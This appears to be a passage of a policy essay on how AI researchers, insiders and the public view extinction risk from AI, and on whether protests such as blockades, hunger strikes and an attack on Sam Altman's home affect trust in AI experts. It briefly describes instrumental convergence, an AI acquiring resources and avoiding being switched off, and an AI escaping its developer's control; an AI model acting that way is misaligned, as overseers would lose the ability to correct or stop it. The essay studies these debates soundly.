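In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included a more open question about what worried them most about AI. Most named everyday misuse rather than extinction, according to the team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The Intelligibberish blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) puts the share who named existential risk at 3%. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while only 9% saw more risks than benefits.

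The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or false information, which are already happening. But the London survey counts against the idea that most AI researchers think mainly about extinction.

Intelligibberish argues that most researchers aren't worried because they haven't studied the question. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This makes it hard to say who the experts are, because someone can be very good at building AI systems without having thought about how those systems might escape control. But many specialists in AI risk chose the subject because they were already worried, so a survey of specialists alone would probably give higher estimates. The audience at a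 Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event began.

Both large surveys are also old by the standards of the field. The London team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before the first "reasoning" models, and the newer evidence shows more concern:

- Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.
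- In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.
- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

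The second result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the experts' examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. Twenty-five interviews are too few to represent a profession. The November result is the most relevant to policy, but someone can want AI to slow down without expecting it to kill anyone.

Much of the disagreement is about the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe caused by AI was five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They differed on whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed 10% of the world's population, which is a political question on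 which computer scientists have no special authority.

Researchers who regard AI as a "normal technology", including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that it will transform society quickly. They compare it with electricity and the internet, and argue that AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They want governments to focus on making society more resilient.

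Their argument is strongest against forecasts that AI will transform the economy within months, because hospitals and courts rarely change that fast. It is weaker against Benton's worry, since an AI that escaped its developer's control could act without hospitals or courts adopting it.

### Warnings from people inside the industry

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities might outrun people's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing progress, but did not ask for a slowdown.

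In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and gave a much blunter warning, accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote (Fortune, 2026). He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said the risk from present models was low, Common Dreams reported.

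Others gave similar warnings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In *AISN #81* (2026), Hiscott and Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on these risks, describe a surge of public attention that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

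These figures are personal judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that plenty of serious researchers give far lower figures. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes the reaction to Coxon's post largely to the fact that "fear sells". This explains why the post spread but doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

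On 8 October Bengio published a letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years through "motivated reasoning", believing what let him carry on with work he loved. Researchers who follow his advice will be freer to speak, but they will lose access to the companies' unreleased systems and leave the companies with staff who worry less.

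Under the credibility hypothesis, experts may abandon a cause because its radicals embarrass them. In these months experts were instead leaving the industry and moving towards its critics, as three General Electric engineers had in 1976.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion. Its prospectus for investors acknowledged existential risks from AI, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over an omission, so the passage is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe than Hubinger's post is of his own beliefs. But the passage makes it harder for the company to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

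The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. The Turing Award winners are computer scientists, but some other signatories, such as the mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, bring prestige more than specialist knowledge. The same was true of many of the laureates who criticised Greenpeace over Golden Rice.

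### What disagreement does to the experts' authority

On the same day, the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning group, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which begins with the words "Experts agree". Recursive self-improvement means AI building better versions of itself. Climate campaigners can safely say that experts agree about warming, but anyone who says the same about AI catastrophe invites opponents to quote the London survey, and may then look careless or dishonest. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists feared this kind of error.

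Disagreement also helps the companies because they go on building while people argue. As with the climate, inaction favours the industry.

Yet a warning can persuade people without a majority of experts behind it. About half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Many people would find that alarming even after hearing from the other half. The cause also depends less on any one claim of consensus, so if a scandal discredited one group of experts, there would still be others who had reached the same view independently.

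### What employment does to it

Many of the people who know the most advanced AI systems best work for the firms that build them, whereas most climate scientists work for universities and public institutes, with oil companies on the other side of the debate. Field and colleagues found that researchers at AI firms took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The firms' researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems. They may also overrate a technology to which they have devoted their careers, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

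Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Coxon responded by telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had left the company two months before he would have received any of his shares. Benton has also moved to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

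People usually find a statement more believable when it could harm the speaker's interests. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is such a statement, and a lay person can weigh it without understanding alignment research. People have less reason to suspect him of advertising here than with his 10% estimate, because customers and investors would rather hear that a solution is on its way. The admission therefore gives the public some evidence about whether the safeguards are ready, a technical question they can't check themselves.

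AI protesters also face a problem that climate groups don't, because some of the people whose warnings they quote work at the companies they protest against. If a protest outside the office made those employees feel threatened, they might stop speaking in public, and the movement would lose sources whom nobody outside the industry could replace.

### What the public already believes

Before the warnings of September 2026, most Americans already said they feared AI. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults taken eleven months before those warnings. The Quinnipiac figure below comes from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026), and the AP-NORC figures come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

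| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | October 2025 | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| YouGov | October 2025 | 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that people would lose control of AI |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly |
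| AP-NORC | October 2026 | About 80% thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control |

The pollsters asked different questions, so the table can't show whether concern rose after Coxon resigned. It does show that a majority were already concerned before the resignation. They didn't necessarily work out the danger by themselves, because well-known researchers had been warning about it for years and films had depicted it.

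These opinions may also not be very firm. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Some of this support is also unrelated to extinction. The AP-NORC respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under control, and a truck driver can fear for his job without relying on computer scientists.

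None of these polls tested whether hearing from experts changes people's minds. People at the Harvard event answered a survey about their views before and after it, but they had chosen to attend, and any change could have come from the arguments rather than the speakers' standing. An experimenter could separate the two by giving everyone the same argument and randomly attributing it to university researchers, employees of AI companies or no one in particular.

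Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reports. Politicians could have read the YouGov poll a year earlier, but perhaps they felt able to repeat a fear that many voters already had only once people who build the technology had confirmed it. The size of the online audience must have mattered too.

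### A movement without a consensus to invoke

The movement to limit AI fits neither of the two main types. It doesn't ask people to disbelieve most experts, as opponents of vaccines do, but it also can't invoke a consensus as strong as the one on climate change, because researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by orders of magnitude. When it makes modest claims, it is closest to the type that invokes a consensus. For example, 78% of experts in a survey by Severin Field, described by Intelligibberish, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

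The movement also depends more on expert authority for some demands than for others. To support a slowdown, people need only believe that the danger is serious and the companies are not ready, and many already believe something like this. A law that let companies release a system once it had passed a safety test would require the public to trust whoever designed the test, and to trust them again each time a system passed. If radical tactics damage trust in AI experts, they should therefore do less harm to campaigners who want development to stop than to moderates who want it to continue under expert supervision.

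## Radical protest about AI in 2025 and 2026

Protests about the dangers of advanced AI have so far been small. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, a little over 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested about four. By comparison, police arrested 1,414 people at the 1977 anti-nuclear protest at Seabrook. People who worry about AI disagree about whether such protests will damage trust in the experts their cause relies on, and they have little direct evidence to settle the question.

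### The groups and their protests

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in 2023. The group wants to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely. It holds legal rallies, lobbies governments and has proposed an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These tactics make it a moderate group, although some people who work on AI safety through research and policy advice regard it as their movement's activist wing.

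Stop AI, formed in California in 2024, is more clearly a radical flank. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, and its members block company doors. The group said before one sit-down at OpenAI that at least six people would risk arrest. Police arrested three for trespassing at the protest, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. In November 2025, while several members were awaiting trial, someone from their defence team served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A month later, police arrested Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter at OpenAI's offices, which a judge had barred him from visiting, KQED reported.

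Reichstadter had also taken part in the first hunger strikes against AI companies. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) describes three men protesting in the two cities that September. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, asked the head of Google DeepMind to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. UnHerd (2026) reports that several business and technology publications covered the strikes, but that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded.

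The main protests since then have used a mixture of tactics:

| Date | Protest | Size |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London | Three men, one of them for 30 days |
| March 2026 | March to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people |
| 20 October 2026 | Rally outside OpenAI | About two dozen people |
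| 19 November 2026 | Rally and sit-in at Anthropic | Over 100 people, about four arrests |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike outside Anthropic | One main striker, with others joining |

Futurism reports that Trazzi organised the March protest under the name Stop the AI Race and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The protest's size in the table comes from Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

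The October rally was part of a walkout in 50 cities and on college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes its organiser, Irreplaceable, as a new group founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders. The group wants Congress to regulate AI, and some signs at OpenAI were about data centres' water use.

On 19 November, dozens of people sat or stood in Anthropic's doorway from about noon, and police arrested four people about two and a half hours later, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) identifies Reichstadter as one of the four and reports that police planned to release them all with a ticket and a court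 date.

Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met. Davis (2026) describes several of them in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, including that Anthropic give up recursive self-improvement and that it spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Anthropic did not immediately reply to Davis's request for comment. The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December.

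Moderates and radicals mix more at these events than the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and the Clamshell Alliance seem to have done. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, spoke at the March protest, and Reichstadter marched in it. In November the crowd at Anthropic included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from the company in September. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, described the protesters as "AI researchers and community members". Television viewers would have struggled to tell which researchers approved of blocking the doors.

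### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to kill people there and was carrying a list of AI executives. ABC7 San Francisco (2026) reported on 8 July that he faced federal and local charges, including attempted murder, and that a judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment.

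The case affected PauseAI because Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages in its public chat forum over the previous two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Anyone could post in the forum, so the messages don't show that PauseAI encouraged him, but they made it easy for its opponents to link the group to the attack.

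Transformer suggests that an attack like this was foreseeable, because experts had warned the public of extinction before building a movement that could turn frightened people towards politics. It compares AI with climate change, where decades of dire warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is some evidence that such warnings don't reliably produce attacks. It is weaker evidence that organising prevents them, since most frightened, unorganised people don't attack anybody either.

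A few months earlier, Stop AI had expelled a co-founder whom one of its leaders accused of punching him in an argument about the organisation. The co-founder then disappeared, and Stop AI warned the police and OpenAI that he might be dangerous. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

Moderates have also cut ties over violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. His dismissal shows how much a moderate group feared guilt by association, but not whether the public would have blamed it. In the Austrian climate experiment, moderates gained support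 only when they distanced themselves from radicals, so the center's caution may have been sensible.

### The argument against a protest movement

Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator, thinks the AI safety community's two main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He told Transformer that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He argues that campaigners would have to take up popular issues such as data centres and child safety to attract mass support, and might neglect the risk of extinction.

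Leicht objects more to populism than to lawbreaking, so the objection applies to a peaceful coalition as much as to a blockade. Some people who share PauseAI's goal object instead to its image. They think its slogans and street protests remind people of activists who damage paintings and block roads, and that this makes the public trust arguments about AI safety less. PauseAI does not damage paintings or block roads.

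The climate experiments give little support to this second objection, since even road blockades seldom made people think worse of moderate groups. But in the French experiment, extreme protests reduced support for climate policies as well as for the activists. A campaign for an AI treaty could lose support in the same way, even if trust in researchers did not fall.

Partisanship is a more serious danger. After the March for Science, liberals thought better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them. Concern about AI has not yet split as clearly along party lines. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's resignation. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, had gone to Berkeley in February 2026 to meet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of extinction. If conservatives came to see AI safety as a left-wing cause,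 Cruz would find it harder to say such things.

The movement's allies may do more than its tactics to bring that about. Support for school vaccine requirements fell among Republicans after vaccine opponents allied with groups on the right, but hardly changed among Democrats. Irreplaceable's founders come from the climate, civil rights and labour movements. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq in New York on the same day as the arrests at Anthropic. The Nasdaq protesters objected to the risk to workers' pensions and to Anthropic's role in surveillance and war. A conservative who fears superintelligence might feel out of place at either protest, even if nobody broke the law.

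But even before the protests began, not everyone saw the experts as neutral or normal. Many of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good. A former Biden official said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as left-wing, while "in DC, on the left they think EAs are the devil."

Working behind the scenes can damage credibility too. When researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, one of the main complaints was that it was too insular. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that because the community relied on fundraising and private deals, outsiders found it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations". Protest seems most likely to damage credibility by reducing trust in motives, so the alternative Leicht compares it with carries some of the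 same risk.

Critics also fear that activism will drive away researchers and officials. So far, some researchers have moved toward activism instead. Coxon and Krueger came to the November protest, and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, told reporters that governments should step in. Soares, who had long thought that persuading the general public was a distraction, spoke at the March protest. But people who come to a protest are the ones least bothered by it, and a researcher who stopped signing public letters because of the sit-in would be much harder to notice.

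The earlier cases give mixed evidence on whether radical protest alienates experts. No surviving account shows that experts abandoned UCS because of the Seabrook occupation, but many French researchers publicly opposed the activists who destroyed GM field trials. This is probably because the French activists attacked the scientists' work, while Clamshell occupied a utility's construction site. A blockade of Anthropic falls between these cases, because a company owns the building but the researchers inside include some of the people most worried about AI.

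### The argument for public pressure

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks expert warnings will fail without the backing of organised voters. He told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that if the AI safety movement stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out." McCoy argues that persuasion alone can't match the industry's money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026. Sherman similarly says that "we need to make unsafe AI bad for business."

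The history of technical disputes partly supports them. AIDS researchers listened more to statisticians' advice once activists took it up. Where dam regulators had a lot of discretion, formal objections were associated with clear delays only when protest accompanied them. American dentists and doctors agreed in supporting fluoridation, but voters rejected it in most referendums.

Recent events in AI fit the argument less well. Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience and drew responses from politicians, although he hadn't blocked anything. Reichstadter went 30 days without food and received press coverage but no response from the company. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Coxon's warning came a year later and other insiders backed it. Even so, an expert who gives up a job can evidently attract far more attention than the protesters have, without inconveniencing anyone. That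 attention may not lead to legislation, and McCoy may be right that politicians need to hear from organised voters.

McCoy and Sherman argue for a broad movement rather than blockades. Transformer reports a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Sherman wants to start with what people already care about, such as their children or a data centre being built nearby. Legal rallies and town meetings would be enough to do this.

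Protesters who block doors give different reasons. "We have to take nonviolent direct action at the location of the crime," Phoebe Thomas Sorgen said at Anthropic in November. Others think experts who warn of great danger are hard to believe if they carry on as normal. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, finds a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. Climate scientists who break the law make the same argument about sincerity, but experiments testing it have had conflicting results.

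Stop AI might also make PauseAI look reasonable by contrast, but in the climate experiments this contrast effect was usually small or absent. People also have to know about both groups to compare them. The M25 blockades made headlines across Britain, and Friends of the Earth was already well known. Most Americans have probably never heard of PauseAI, so any contrast is more likely to benefit people legislators and journalists already know, such as Yoshua Bengio.

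The protesters can quote the companies they are protesting against, an advantage most climate activists lacked. Trazzi told reporters in March that "it's the lab CEOs themselves" who say the risk is real. According to Davis, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. A sit-in at Anthropic seems unlikely to make people doubt a warning that Anthropic itself gave.

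Protesters lose this advantage when they claim more than their sources support. Sorgen also said that recursive self-improvement at Anthropic was "already out of control". The 2026 International AI Safety Report had concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and Anthropic's disclosure of a threshold doesn't contradict that. Henry Kendall of UCS would have worried more about Sorgen's claim than about the blocked door. In 2025 Reichstadter wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race". Such language makes it easy for a company to ignore the technical point.

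### What polls and politicians can show

The national polls on AI risk can't show how the public reacted to these protests. YouGov asked Americans about extinction in October 2025, shortly after the first hunger strikes, but a single survey can't measure a change in opinion. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC published their polls in September and October 2026, before the arrests at Anthropic. Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed would also have hidden any effect of a rally by two dozen people.

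Even a well-timed poll would probably miss the effect of protests this small. In the experiment on the arrested environmental scientist, the arrest reduced trust in other scientists in the same field by 0.25 standard deviations. Suppose the sit-in at Anthropic reduced trust in AI researchers by the same amount among people who heard about it, but only 5% of Americans did (an invented figure). Average trust would fall by 5% × 0.25 = 0.0125 standard deviations. To detect that reliably, a pollster would need to survey about 100,000 people before the protest and another 100,000 after it. If everyone had heard about the sit-in, about 250 people each time would be enough.

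Based on this arithmetic, the protests have probably not yet changed the public's trust in AI experts much, whichever side is right about tactics. But steady polls don't prove that blockades are harmless, because the same tactic could do 20 times as much damage if everyone saw it on the news.

The experiments described so far tested protest about climate, animal rights and other causes. An experiment on AI protest would be easy to run. Each participant would read about a march, a blockade, a hunger strike, a violent attack or no protest. All participants would then read the same warning from an AI researcher and rate the researcher's competence and honesty.

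Statements by legislators are also a poor guide to the protests' effects. Cruz was responding to a researcher's resignation, and Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares a month before the march at which Soares spoke. Both senators were paying attention to people who claim expertise on AI, not to protesters who had blocked doors. This fits the view that expert credibility is the movement's main asset, but neither senator was commenting on the protests.

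Opponents of a slowdown have also attacked moderates' credibility over their funding and coordination. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accused effective altruists of using political committees, charities and research groups to build public support for a slowdown. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". These charges concern normal parts of moderate campaigning and do not depend on anything the protesters did, so they are not evidence that companies have used the attack on Altman's home against moderate groups. If companies did, they would be doing what American politicians did when they used arson at abortion clinics to discredit the whole anti-abortion movement.

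### How each tactic might affect trust in AI experts

Data from other causes can help to compare some of these tactics, but applying the results to AI always involves an analogy.

| Tactic | Likely effect on trust in AI experts | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal march | Little change on average, with some risk of dividing left and right if researchers march as a group | Surveys and experiments on scientists and climate protest |
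| Blockade by activists | Little or no more harm than a march to experts who stay away | One experiment on environmental scientists |
| Hunger strike by activists | Probably small | Analogy only |
| Researcher's arrest | A moderate loss for the researcher and a small one for colleagues | One experiment on an environmental scientist |
| Violence | Unclear for the public, but likely to make company employees less willing to speak | Experiments on violent protest for the public, and analogy for the employees |

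The evidence is most direct for the comparison between a march and a blockade. In the American experiment on offshore drilling, trust in environmental scientists was about the same whether the protesters marched legally or broke the law. But AI researchers are more divided than environmental scientists, so someone annoyed by a blockade can easily find a qualified person who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

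A hunger strike should annoy people less than disruptive protest does. In the experiments on disruptive protest, people withdrew support mainly when tactics seemed to harm others, and hunger strikers harm only themselves. Callender's demands are extreme, but radical demands did not change support for moderates in the climate and animal rights experiments. The bigger risk is that the striker seems unstable and the cause seems strange. When people in effective altruism discussed the 2025 strikes, some argued that the strikes would mostly reach people who already agreed and might encourage others to hurt themselves. Others thought their colleagues had been too quick to call the strikes useless.

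The closest precedent is the French hunger strike over GM maize, in which the strikers asked an elected government to keep a promise it had already made. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that Callender is relying on "bad press for Anthropic" to pressure the company. A company that has just raised more than $81 billion can withstand a lot of bad press. But if Anthropic committed to specific precautions and then failed to take them, a later striker would be in a position more like that of the French activists.

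An arrest would damage some researchers' credibility more than others'. The experiments on protesting scientists suggest that most of the damage may come from taking a side, which Coxon has already done, so an arrest might not hurt him much more. A professor whom legislators regard as a neutral adviser would have more credibility to lose, and so might that professor's colleagues.

Violence could hurt the movement even if the public's opinion of experts never changed. In some experiments, moderates gained from the contrast with people who threw stones or vandalised property, but an attempt on someone's life is far more extreme than anything in those experiments. American health departments during the pandemic, where many officials left after harassment, are a more relevant comparison. Opponents of vaccines could benefit from those departures, but the AI movement relies on employees of AI companies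 as witnesses and will lose them if they become afraid to be recognised.
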